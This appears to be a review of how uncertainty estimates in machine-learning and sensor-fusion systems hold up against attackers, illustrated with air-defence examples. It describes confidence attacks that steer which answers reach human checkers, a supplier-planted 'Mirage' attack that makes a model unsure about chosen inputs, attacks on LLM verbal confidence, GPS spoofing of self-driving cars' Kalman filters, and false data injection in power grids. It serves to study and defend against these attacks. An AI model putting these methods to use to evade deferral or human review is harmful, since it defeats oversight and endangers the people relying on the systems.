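*Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* uses the posterior to build an ambiguity set, which is a set of possible distributions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) allows an adversary to choose any distribution from such a set and to respond to earlier events, which is closer to a series of contests with the same opponent.

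Caution of this kind can also help an attacker who sends decoys to exhaust the defender's interceptors. In the radar example, suppose the prior for an armed drone lies anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, and the priors for an armed drone and a decoy sum to 0.8. The probability of an armed drone after the radar return then ranges from 26 to 76 per cent. Holding fire has a worst-case expected loss of 7.6, compared with 6 for firing, so the defender fires under the robust rule, even though the ordinary calculation with equal priors favoured holding fire.

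Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, guard against a different problem, a change in the inputs after the decision. Their rule gives each decision *d* the worst value it could have if certain variables shifted by up to ε, then picks the decision with the best worst value:

robust decision = the *d* that maximises the minimum of *U*_d(*x*, *z*′), over all *z*′ within ε of *z*

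Here *U*_d is the usefulness of the decision, *x* is the variables that stay fixed, and *z* is those that may shift. The method then chooses which further cases to label so that the robust decision becomes clear sooner.

Harikumar and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on records from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, where the decision was how soon a patient should return for a follow-up. In a synthetic test with three possible decisions, the method had better average and worst-case results than five alternatives on perturbed inputs, but an earlier method without the robust rule was more accurate on unperturbed ones. The test also gave one decision much smoother outcomes than the others, so a stable choice was available. On the medical data, the method matched or beat the alternatives at moderate values of ε but did worse at a very large one because it became too pessimistic.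 The tests involved no sensors, military data or live opponent, and the method assumes that someone can specify which variables may shift and by how much.

### Results on unfamiliar data

Most evidence for uncertainty-aware models comes from natural shifts, in which the data change but nobody is trying to deceive the model. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles and some distance-based methods, including DDU, highest at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They rate SNGP slightly lower, followed by Monte Carlo dropout, which tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. These ratings are based on studies that used different models and datasets, and many of the studies used small photographs.

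Sources differ on the last-layer Laplace approximation. Gillis and Trappenberg rate it low for detecting unfamiliar inputs and medium for calibration, while *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites a 2021 result in which its calibration was competitive with that of deep ensembles. The method may be well calibrated but poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods and found that some ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. The study used datasets in which several people had labelled each image, so that their disagreement could stand in for true ambiguity. The ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on how much more common an input is outside the training data than inside it. The ideal score is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for deferral aimed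 at reducing all errors, and epistemic uncertainty alone for finding errors that a better model could avoid.

The choice between total and epistemic uncertainty affects which tracks an operator sees. Suppose one track has aleatoric uncertainty of 0.4 and epistemic uncertainty of 0.1, while another has 0.1 and 0.3. The first ranks higher on total uncertainty, but the second ranks higher on epistemic uncertainty. An officer with another sensor may be able to resolve the first track, which is ambiguous. An officer who sees only the same radar picture can probably add more on the second, which is unfamiliar to the model. Paplhám and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which decision an uncertainty estimate is meant to support.

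Newer methods continue to do well on natural shifts in data. *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026) combines dropout with an evidential model and reports that it detects noisy and unfamiliar data in images and tables. It leaves imbalanced datasets to future work, which is a drawback for defence, where hostile examples are often rare.

*Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification* (2025) comes closer to a contested environment. It uses an evidential model to estimate how far a cyber attack has progressed. In a simulated network, the model identified the stages accurately and flagged unfamiliar inputs, which could help defenders notice that attackers had changed tactics. The experiment doesn't show what happens when attackers try to make new tactics look familiar.

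### Results against attackers

Early work suggested that uncertainty estimates would also expose adversarial examples. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that evidential models produce less evidence and more uncertainty when given one. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) cites similar observations for Bayesian neural networks.

Feng and colleagues found errors in the code behind several claims that Bayesian neural networks are robust to adversarial attacks. The apparent robustness disappeared once they corrected the errors. They then tested four kinds of Bayesian neural network, including ones trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on images of digits, clothing and everyday objects. Simple attacks defeated all of them. Their uncertainty estimates did not reveal the adversarial examples, even when an attacker who knew the model tried only to make the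 label wrong and not to evade the uncertainty check.

An attack on the label can produce a confident error because it can push the input past the boundary between two labels, where the model would be unsure, and far into the wrong class. Figures in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) fit this explanation. Under a strong attack, the paper's undefended Bayesian network for handwritten digits gave the true digit a typical probability of less than one in ten million. A network that had merely become unsure would have given each of the ten digits a probability of about one in ten.

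Some attacks do raise a model's uncertainty. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) applied three standard label-changing attacks to a model that identifies attributes of faces. Uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout stayed stable on ordinary images and rose sharply under attack, so it could have flagged the altered images without training on examples of attacks. Since these attacks ignored the defence, the finding supports a benefit against attackers who do the same. Feng and colleagues also tested dropout and got a conflicting result, perhaps because the images, networks and attack strengths differed. Their tests deserve more weight because they covered several datasets and methods and showed how mistakes had produced earlier positive results.

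An uncertainty warning has some value even if it catches only careless attackers. When attackers cropped and blurred images to get past the phishing detector, its output was uncertain in at least 100 cases. But an attacker who knows about the warning can target the uncertainty estimate, as Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) describe in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found that an uncertainty-based filter worked well on unfamiliar images but failed once an attacker targeted the uncertainty estimate.

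Arce and colleagues get better results by including the attacker in the model, much as the radar model improved once it included decoys. They treat the observed image *x*′ as a possibly altered version of an unknown original *x*, and average over the originals that could have produced it:

*p*(*y* | *x*′) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) × *p*(*x* | *x*′)

The second factor depends on what the attacker is likely to do, which the defender describes with another probability distribution. The system can carry out this reasoning when an image arrives, or engineers can train the network in advance on simulated attacks drawn from such a distribution. The results for handwritten digits show how often each network was right, before and after a strong attack on the label by someone with full knowledge of the model:

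| Bayesian network | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 6% |
| Conventional adversarial training | 87% | 14% |
| Training on a mix of simulated attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Training against a learned attacker | 96% | 60% |
| Inferring the original when the image arrives | 89% | 81% |

Conventional adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, may be stronger than it looks here, because this version used only simple one-step attacks. The 70 per cent comes from a network trained on the same family of attacks used in the test. The 60 per cent is more encouraging because that network trained against an artificial attacker with no fixed strategy.

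Networks trained on simulated attacks have the defence in their weights, so an attacker with full knowledge of the weights still has to face it. The 81 per cent result is less secure, because Arce and colleagues don't describe a test in which the attacker plans the alteration to defeat the step that infers the original image. Their method for inferring that image also has to compare each new image with the whole training set, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

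The benefit extends to numerical predictions. When Arce and colleagues attacked a network that predicts wine quality, its typical error rose from 0.75 points to more than 15. The version trained against a learned attacker had an error of 0.79 before the attacks and at most 0.96 under them. However, wine scores and handwritten digits are much simpler than radar or video. Feng and colleagues point out that many defences that worked on these digits later failed on harder images.

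## Attacks on the model's stated confidence

An opponent who knows that a system defers uncertain cases to a person can attack the model's stated confidence to influence which answers get checked. A confidence attack changes this confidence, with or without changing the model's answer. Like an ordinary adversarial example, it can use a small, deliberately chosen change to the input, because a classifier computes its label and its confidence from the same scores.

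An overconfidence attack raises the model's stated confidence so that a doubtful case passes without a check. Ledda and colleagues class this as a threat to the system's integrity. An underconfidence attack lowers the stated confidence so that sound answers go to the operator, which they class as a threat to availability because it can overload the people who check them.

### What an accuracy record misses

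Suppose an air-defence system defers every track with a confidence below 0.8 to the watch officer. The classifier labels one track "airliner" with a confidence of 0.62, so the officer should check it. If the opponent raises that figure to 0.97, the track passes as an airliner and the officer has no reason to check it. If the opponent instead lowers the confidence of a correct "airliner" label from 0.95 to 0.60, the officer spends time confirming it.

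An accuracy record shows neither attack, because the labels are the same as before. The defender has to compare the labels with the confidence, and the usual measure for this is the expected calibration error (ECE). Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard estimate. An analyst sorts *N* answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps according to the number of answers *n*_b in each bin:

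ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

In an invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 tracks. It gives 800 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 760 of those labels are right. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 0.62, and 124 are right. The classifier is therefore perfectly calibrated before any attack.

| Attack | Deferred | Accepted unchecked | Errors accepted | Accuracy of labels | ECE |
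|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 40 | 88.4% | 0 |
| Doubtful answers raised to 0.97 | 0 | 1,000 | 116 | 88.4% | 0.07 |
| Sound answers lowered to 0.60 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 88.4% | 0.28 |
| Both | 800 | 200 | 76 | 88.4% | 0.35 |

With both attacks, the officer checks 760 answers that were already right while 76 wrong ones go through.

The ECE would expose all three attacks here if the defender later learned what every track was. But because the ECE is an average, it changes by less than 0.002 if the opponent hides a single bomber among the 1,000 tracks. A low ECE also doesn't make a confidence figure useful. A classifier that gave every track a confidence of 0.884 would have an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its confidence figures to decide which tracks to check.

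### Calibration attacks from 2021 to 2024

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced an attack that makes image classifiers more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, without changing their accuracy. It was the first attack of this kind on uncertainty estimates. It worked against ordinary networks, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and SelectiveNet, a network that learns to reject inputs it is likely to get wrong. Larger ensembles resisted the attack better.

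An attacker who wants to raise a model's confidence in its wrong answers and lower it in its right ones has to know which answers are right. That is a strong assumption when the inputs are strangers' photographs, but an opponent flying a drone usually knows whether it carries a warhead.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, developed the idea into four forms of attack and measured the effect of each. They required every attack to leave the classifier's predicted labels unchanged. One of the classifiers they tested was ResNet-50, a standard image network that correctly labelled 88 per cent of small photographs showing 100 kinds of object.

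| Form of attack | Aim | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92% | 0.05 |
| Underconfidence | Lower the confidence of every answer | 47% | 0.54 |
| Overconfidence | Raise the confidence of every answer | over 99% | 0.12 |
| Maximum miscalibration | Raise wrong answers, lower right ones | 50% | 0.61 |
| Random confidence | Move each answer to a random level | 51% | 0.56 |

For these attacks, an attacker needed only to submit images and see the outputs. The random form is slightly less damaging than maximum miscalibration, but its confidence figures look more natural, so they are less likely to attract attention.

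ECE understates the harm of the overconfidence attack, which seems the mildest of the four by that measure. Obadinma and colleagues tested two types of network on three sets of images, and the attack reduced ECE in four of the six combinations. The classifiers were right at least 88 per cent of the time, so near-total confidence was close to their average accuracy. But under attack, a system that defers to the operator when confidence is below 0.8 would have passed on far fewer of its errors. On traffic signs, ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 99.8 per cent after the attack and was still wrong about 3 per cent of the time.

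Existing detectors of adversarial examples were less reliable against confidence attacks than against attacks that change the label. For the 100 kinds of object, a distance-based detector told attacked images from normal ones with 99 per cent accuracy when the attack changed the label, but with only 80 per cent accuracy for underconfidence attacks and 75 per cent for overconfidence attacks, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When the attacker had full knowledge of a traffic-sign classifier, though, the same detector's accuracy stayed above 92 per cent for confidence attacks.

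### Newer targets and weaker assumptions

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended confidence attacks to other kinds of model and to attackers who know less. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* shows how an attacker can steer a model's whole predicted distribution, its spread as well as its average, without knowing the true answer. In one test, a winery altered the measurements it reported to a rating agency. This raised the agency's Bayesian neural network's estimate of the chance that the wine would score above 7.5 for quality from almost zero to more than 90 per cent.

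Keeping details of the network secret gave it little protection. The paper also reports tests of attackers who did not know the network's design, attackers who had only a third of the training data, and attackers who knew only the seven most informative of its eleven inputs. All three kinds could reshape the distribution about as well as an attacker with full knowledge. An attacker limited to the seven least informative inputs did much worse, which is a reason to guard the most influential sensors first.

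Raising this kind of model's uncertainty was easier than lowering it. Obadinma and colleagues had found the same with ordinary networks. In all 12 of their comparisons, lowering confidence by ten points took fewer queries than raising it by ten points. This favours an opponent who wants to flood the operator. But *The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports the opposite for graph neural networks, which classify items by the links between them. An overconfidence attack pushed confidence almost to 1, while an underconfidence attack in the earlier style often failed.

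That earlier attack fell short partly because it aims to lower the top label's probability and raise the runner-up's. With ten labels, it can stop when the top two have 50 per cent each, whereas maximum uncertainty would mean 10 per cent for each label. The difference hardly matters for a system that defers below 0.8, because either result sends the case to the operator. A defender shouldn't count on such failures, since a better-designed attack may avoid them.

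Attacks can sometimes raise a model's stated confidence without targeting it. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) applied three strong attacks to CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. On most of the 16 datasets, the model became both less accurate and less uncertain. An operator who checked the least certain answers first would have reached many of these errors last.

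Language models can also state their confidence in words, and *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested how easily an attacker can change it. In tests built around phrases such as "I'm 25% confident", a small Llama 3 model's average confidence fell from 87 to 62 per cent, while GPT-3.5's fell by about three points. The Llama model also abandoned 28 per cent of its initially correct answers, so a record of its accuracy would have revealed this attack. Both models are old, and the difference between their results is a reason to test each new model separately.

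A supplier can train a model to be unsure about a chosen group of inputs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes one such attack, Mirage, and tests it on photographs of faces and objects and on census and credit records. In the version most useful to the attacker, the model's confidence on the chosen group was clearly separate from its confidence on other inputs. A classifier altered in this way could label one type of aircraft correctly but always send it for review. A calibration test would find the fault only if the test data contained enough aircraft of that type.

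### The dispute over Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network averages over many sets of weights, and some researchers have argued that this alone should protect it from attack. Carbone and colleagues (2020) made an early version of the argument in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, and *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* completed the proof.

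Real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Few possible arrangements of pixels look like an aircraft, for instance. Training determines a network's output on that small part, but not how the output changes in directions that lead away from it, and adversarial examples exploit those directions. The proof shows that for every network that fits the data perfectly, there is another that fits equally well and whose output slopes the opposite way in those directions. These slopes cancel in the average over all such networks, so an attacker cannot use the slope of the average to find a damaging change.

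Suppose, for example, that *z* was always zero in the training data, so the models *x* + 5*z* and *x* − 5*z* fit equally well. If an attacker raises *z* to 0.2, one score rises by 1 and the other falls by 1. The average stays the same, and the operator can tell from the new disagreement between the models that something is unusual. But if an approximate method has kept three *x* + 5*z* models for each *x* − 5*z* model, the average rises by 0.5.

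The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, unlimited training data, a perfect fit, the exact posterior and data that lie on a flat surface. No network in use meets these conditions. The proof covers only gradient-based attacks, although the 2022 paper reports that Bayesian networks also resisted other attacks in its experiments.

Feng and colleagues accept the theory but reject the experiments. Besides the coding errors they found, they criticise weak tests, such as single-step attacks. A test can also fail because the computed slope is too small to guide the attack, which makes a model look safe even when a small change to the input would be damaging.

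Attacks also differ in what they try to change. A Bayesian neural network's prediction is the average of its sampled networks' predictions, so a fair test should attack that average. Some tests instead computed the best input change for each sampled network and averaged those changes, which makes a weaker attack.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether Bayesian networks could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones under attack. The attacked networks mostly rejected the familiar images. In an air-defence system, this would send ordinary traffic to the operator and let new objects through. Consistent with their view, an attack in *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025) reduced the accuracy of a Bayesian deepfake detector by 93.5 per cent on average across five groups of fakes.

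The two sides disagree less about whether uncertainty can flag adversarial examples, which is the question that matters most for deferral. Even the 2022 paper that defends Bayesian networks says that carefully designed attacks have easily fooled methods that use uncertainty this way. The theorem may still be useful to network designers, but buyers have no good reason to treat the word "Bayesian" as evidence of protection.

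Ensembles have resisted these attacks somewhat better, since an attack on one network often works less well on another. Obadinma and colleagues averaged the outputs of two networks with different designs, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and attacked only the transformer. The ensemble's average confidence still fell from 92 per cent to 71 per cent when the attacker could only query the transformer, and to 64 per cent when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

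The ECE in the full-knowledge case was only 0.05. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so given the pair's average confidence, its accuracy must have been below 69 per cent, down from at least 89 per cent. Either the attack changed many of the pair's answers, in which case an accuracy record would have exposed it, or the published figures contain an error. The ensemble was also small, with only two members.

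### Adversarial training and recalibration

Adversarial training usually prepares a model for attacks on the label it predicts. Ledda and colleagues argue that it also protects the model's confidence, so defenders may not need a special method. A model is least certain at the boundary between two labels, so training that makes it hard to push an input across the boundary also makes it hard to push the input close enough to make the model very unsure.

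Overconfidence attacks are harder too, because adversarial training makes a model cautious. For two labels, Ledda and colleagues derive the probability that the trained model will give:

stated probability = *z* − β(2*z* − 1)

Here *z* is the true probability and β is how far an attacker can shift the model's probability. If *z* is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the model outputs 0.74. With a deferral threshold of 0.8, that track goes to the operator even when nobody is attacking.

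Tests on 23 adversarially trained image classifiers are consistent with this. Before any attack, 21 of them had an average confidence below their accuracy. After an overconfidence attack, nine of the 23 were overconfident.

The adversarially trained models were weaker at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Ledda and colleagues mixed in images from new classes that resembled the training classes, as a new drone may resemble an old one, and measured how often a new image had a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. Under the stronger attack, this share fell from about 82 per cent to about 65 per cent for five of the six models tested. For the sixth, it fell from 84 to 35 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The tests measured only aleatoric uncertainty, so they don't show how well adversarial training protects estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

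The benefit also depends on the attacks used in training. Arce and colleagues attacked the entropy of a Bayesian network trained on simple label attacks, and found that it was poorly calibrated even though it had seemed robust. Another network, which they trained on a mixture of simulated attacks, kept giving reliable predictions.

Adversarial training can damage calibration. Emde and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks under four confidence attacks. On the large ImageNet collection of photographs, the most damaging attack raised the ordinary network's calibration error from 4 to 47 percentage points, but the adversarially trained network's only from 9 to 14. On a collection of smaller photographs, the adversarially trained network's error was 21 points before any attack, higher than the ordinary network's 19 points under the worst attack. Adversarial training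 also reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 88 to 79 per cent in Obadinma and colleagues' tests on the 100 kinds of object.

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* proposes adversarial training that also controls how much evidence the model reports. This training made CLIP's uncertainty under attack more consistent with its uncertainty on clean images, which should make deferral more useful. The published attacks mainly aim to change labels, so an attacker who targets the new evidence measure may do better.

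Recalibration takes less computation because it only adjusts the confidence figures of a finished model. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides all of a model's scores by one number chosen on clean data. It works well when there is no attack, but under the maximum miscalibration attack, ResNet-50 with temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.64, slightly worse than the 0.61 without it. A single number can't correct an attack that raises the model's confidence in some answers and lowers it in others.

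Obadinma and colleagues propose compression scaling, which moves low confidence scores into a higher range. It reduced the ECE under attack to 0.22 for the same network and to between 0.07 and 0.14 in the other five tests. The method assumes that the classifier is usually right and that low scores are therefore probably due to an attack. This could be dangerous in a system with deferral. If the new range lies above 0.8, genuinely doubtful tracks no longer reach the operator, which is also the effect of an overconfidence attack.

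### Certified bounds on calibration

Training and recalibration may fail against a new attack. Certification instead gives a mathematical limit on what any change up to a given size can do. Emde and colleagues start from two existing guarantees for changes of that size or smaller: the label stays the same, and the confidence stays between a lower and an upper limit.

A common way to get these guarantees is to run the classifier on many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and combine the answers. A small change to the input then has only a limited effect on the result. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which would take far too long on ordinary equipment for a crew with seconds to decide.

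They calculate the worst calibration over a whole set of answers from the limits for each answer. This is simple for the Brier score, another common measure, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score is worst when every right answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer its highest. Suppose an attacker could lower a right answer's confidence from 0.9 to 0.75 and raise a wrong answer's from 0.6 to 0.8. The score is (0.1² + 0.6²) / 2 ≈ 0.19 before an attack and at most (0.25² + 0.8²) / 2 ≈ 0.35 after one.

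The ECE is harder to bound because a small change in confidence can move an answer into another bin. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the worst combination of such changes. The search may miss a worse case, so its result is approximate and gives less assurance than the Brier bound.

Their results on small photographs show how quickly the protection weakens. The size of a change is the square root of the summed squared changes to all colour values, which range from 0 to 1. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the answer is right and no change up to a given size can alter it. The last two columns give the approximate worst-case ECE in percentage points, first after conventional adversarial training and then after the better of two new methods that train on calibration attacks.

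| Size of change covered | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, conventional | Worst-case ECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3 | 41.3 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4 | 47.1 |

The largest change in the table, spread evenly over the image, alters each colour value by less than 2 per cent of the full range, whereas a pattern painted on a vehicle changes many pixels far more. With a change of that size, barely a third of the answers are both right and certified, and their confidence could still be wrong by about 47 points on average. The new training methods helped most where the guarantee was weakest, and on ImageNet they improved the bound by only 1 to 2 per cent.

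The calibration bound also covers only answers whose label the system can certify, and it describes a set of answers rather than the particular track on the screen. It would be most useful to whoever decides whether to field a system or keep it running. Emde and colleagues point out that an attacker may spoil calibration so that a model's owner withdraws it for investigation. Knowing the worst case would help the owner judge how much an opponent could worsen calibration with small changes.

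### Prediction sets under bounded changes

Conformal prediction guarantees how often a set of labels will contain the right one, but an opponent who alters the inputs breaks its assumptions. Emde et al. cite two methods that extend the guarantee to altered inputs, by Hechtlinger et al. (2019) and Gendler et al. (2022). A defender can extend the guarantee by proving that no permitted change to an input will raise any label's score by more than some amount *c*. Smoothing with random noise is one way to obtain such a limit.

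The defender then adds *c* to the threshold. A label enters the ordinary set if its score is no higher than a threshold *t*, and the true label's score meets this condition with a probability of at least 1 − δ. An attack can raise that score to at most *t* + *c*, so the wider set still contains the true label:

P(true label is in the wider set, after a permitted change) ≥ 1 − δ

Robustness makes the sets larger. Suppose, as before, that a label's score is 1 minus its probability, the threshold is 0.85, and a track has probabilities of 70 per cent for a drone, 25 per cent for a decoy and 5 per cent for a bird. The ordinary set is {drone, decoy}. If an attacker can raise a score by up to 0.10, the threshold becomes 0.95 and the set becomes {drone, decoy, bird}. This set contains every label, so the guarantee holds but doesn't help the officer. A better classifier or a tighter limit on the attacker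 would make the set smaller.

The guarantee requires clean calibration data and an original input from the same population. It covers a familiar drone with a slightly altered radar return, but not a new type of decoy, because the decoy isn't an altered version of a familiar input. The guarantee limits how often the set misses the right label, but it doesn't limit the size of the set. An opponent who can't remove the true label may still be able to add false ones, and a system that defers every track with more than one label will then send all the affected tracks to the operator.

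## Sensor fusion and GPS spoofing

Navigation systems have used uncertainty estimates since the 1960s, long before image classifiers did. They usually use a Kalman filter, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of position (sensor fusion) and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) surveyed 18 sensor fusion papers from leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, and found that 14 used a Kalman filter. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, still describes a version of the filter as a common choice.

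Sensor fusion should help protect against GPS spoofing, because the filter also uses readings from sensors that the opponent hasn't tampered with. An opponent can still exploit the way the filter weights each reading by comparing uncertainties.

### How the filter weighs a reading

For example, the filter might estimate a car's sideways position on the road, in metres. It adds the movement that the car's accelerometers and gyroscopes have measured to its last estimate, which gives a predicted position *x* with a variance *P*. Variance is the square of the typical error, so a *P* of 0.01 square metres means a typical error of 0.1 metres. *P* grows with each prediction because the motion sensors make small errors that add up.

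A GPS reading *z* then arrives with its own variance *R*. The filter compares it with the prediction and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = *x* + *K*(*z* − *x*)

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

new variance = (1 − *K*)*P*

The fraction *K*, called the gain, sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction toward the reading. It is close to 0 when the prediction is much more certain than the reading, and close to 1 when the prediction is much less certain.

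Most systems first check whether the reading is plausible. The usual check is a chi-squared test, which accepts a reading if

(*z* − *x*)² / (*P* + *R*) ≤ 3.841

The denominator is the variance the difference should have if *P* and *R* are both right. With normally distributed errors, about one genuine reading in twenty fails the test, and the filter discards it or gives it less weight. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) reports that the drone autopilot PX4 uses the same kind of filter and test, and that it treats a long run of rejected readings as a sign of spoofing or a faulty sensor.

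The test limits how far a single false reading can move the estimate. The largest difference that passes is √(3.841(*P* + *R*)), and multiplying it by the gain gives

largest shift ≈ 1.96*P* / √(*P* + *R*)

Here are two illustrative cases with *R* = 0.09, a typical GPS error of 0.3 metres:

| State variance *P* | Gain *K* | Largest difference that passes | Largest shift per update |
|---|---|---|---|
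| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.62 m | 0.06 m |
| 0.81 | 0.9 | 1.86 m | 1.67 m |

The prediction's typical error is nine times as large in the second case, but a false reading can move the estimate 27 times as far. A filter that reports its uncertainty correctly is easiest to mislead when it is most uncertain, because high uncertainty makes the test more lenient and gives more weight to any reading that passes.

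Understating the uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. If the true variance were 0.81 but the filter used 0.01, it would reject about half of all genuine GPS readings and give the rest a weight of only a tenth, so it would rarely correct its own errors. Making the test stricter by lowering the limit from 3.841 to 1 would cut the largest shift in the second case from 1.67 to 0.85 metres, but the filter would then reject almost a third of genuine readings.

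Accepting a false reading also affects later ones. The formula for the new variance doesn't contain *z*, so the variance falls by the same amount whether the reading was true or false. In the second case it falls from 0.81 to 0.081. Suppose another sensor, also with a variance of 0.09, now reports the car's true position, 1.67 metres from the corrupted estimate. Its test value is about 16, far above the limit, and the filter rejects the true reading as an outlier. (This leaves out the variance that the next prediction adds, which would have to be large to change the result.)

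### Taking over a self-driving car's position

Shen and colleagues found the same effect in the localisation software of Apollo, the system Baidu uses in self-driving taxis in China. The software combines GPS and motion sensors with a lidar locator, which matches laser scans of the surroundings to a stored map. Its normal error is about five centimetres.

The researchers first looked for the most damaging false GPS readings in each ten-second stretch of a recorded four-minute drive. In 71 per cent of the stretches, even the best attack moved the position estimate by less than 50 centimetres. A car has to drift about 90 centimetres to leave a local road and about 2.4 metres to enter the opposite lane, so fusion protected the car most of the time. In 14 per cent of the stretches, however, the estimate moved by more than two metres. The filter had begun to reject the lidar positions as outliers,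 so the false GPS signal controlled the estimate.

These take-overs mostly happened when the filter's state or the lidar locator had high uncertainty. The correlations were moderate (0.42 and 0.44), but when the researchers varied each factor separately in an artificial drive, higher uncertainty again let false readings move the estimate further. With noise-free sensors in that drive, no attack moved the estimate by more than eight centimetres. Ordinary sensor noise and map-matching errors create the vulnerable periods, so an attacker can't easily cause one but can wait for it.

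Shen and colleagues then tested a complete attack on six recorded drives. When the attack could last two minutes and used the best settings for each drive, it made the car leave the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts and enter the wrong lane in at least 91.3 per cent, although the detailed results give 91.1 per cent for one drive. An attacker wouldn't know the best settings in advance. With settings chosen from other drives, the attack made the car leave the road in an average of 84.2 per cent of attempts and enter the wrong lane in 80.7 per cent.

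Random false positions, by comparison, succeeded in only 3.7 and 0.2 per cent of attempts on the drive where the researchers tried them. A manufacturer that tested this filter with random GPS faults would have concluded that it was safe. With two less accurate filters, whose normal errors were more than a metre, random positions put the car off the road more than 95 per cent of the time.

The rest of the car's software offered little protection, because in this design only the localisation software checks whether the car is in its lane. The cameras and other perception sensors look for obstacles. When the position estimate drifts to the right, the car steers left to correct an error that doesn't exist.

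All these figures come from recorded sensor traces, supplemented with simulation, and the researchers didn't attack a moving car. Five of the six recordings lacked the map that the lidar locator needs, so the researchers substituted a perfect locator, which should have made the attack harder. But they also assumed that an attacker could follow the car and measure its position to within centimetres. Apollo was the only production system they could obtain, so the results don't show whether other companies' cars have the same weakness.

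*The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that acceleration and fast cruising made the filter more vulnerable, because the car's motion affects how the prediction step calculates uncertainty. Shen and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that motion made little difference to take-overs. Attacks that took account of the car's motion drove it off the road in 82 per cent of attempts, compared with 59.5 per cent for the 2020 method, and into the wrong lane in 73.5 per cent, compared with 45.5. The 2020 method did much worse here than in the original study, so success rates evidently depend a good deal on the test set-up. Zhang and colleagues also report attacks on real vehicles, which the 2020 study lacked. Manufacturers who test only at a steady, moderate speed could miss the added vulnerability.

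### False data that passes every residual test

A residual is the difference between a reading and the value that the system's estimate implies. Many tests, including the chi-squared test, check for large residuals, and they all miss false data that leaves the residuals unchanged.

The classic proof comes from electricity grids. A control centre estimates the state of the grid from many meter readings, then uses the residuals to find bad ones. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) that an intruder who knows the layout of the grid can change several readings together without changing any residual.

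Write the readings as *z* = *Hx* + *e*, where *x* is the true state, *H* describes how each reading depends on it, and *e* is the meter error. The control centre computes an estimate *x̂* and checks the residuals *z* − *Hx̂*. If the intruder adds *Hc* to the readings, for any change *c*, the usual least-squares estimate moves to *x̂* + *c*. The residuals are then

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

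which is what they were before the attack.

For example, in a small invented grid, one meter measures the power in line A, another measures line B, and a third measures the total, all in megawatts.

| Readings | Line A | Line B | Total | Estimate for line A | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 40 | 60 | 101 | 40.3 | 0.3 |
| One false | 70 | 60 | 101 | 60.3 | 9.7 |
| Two false, consistent | 70 | 60 | 131 | 70.3 | 0.3 |

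The single false reading stands out because it conflicts with the other two. The consistent pair of false readings makes the estimate wrong by 30 megawatts, but its residuals are identical to those of the genuine readings, so no threshold can detect it. More accurate meters wouldn't help. The operators would need to secure at least two of the three meters, because any two determine both flows and the intruder could then no longer make a consistent change.

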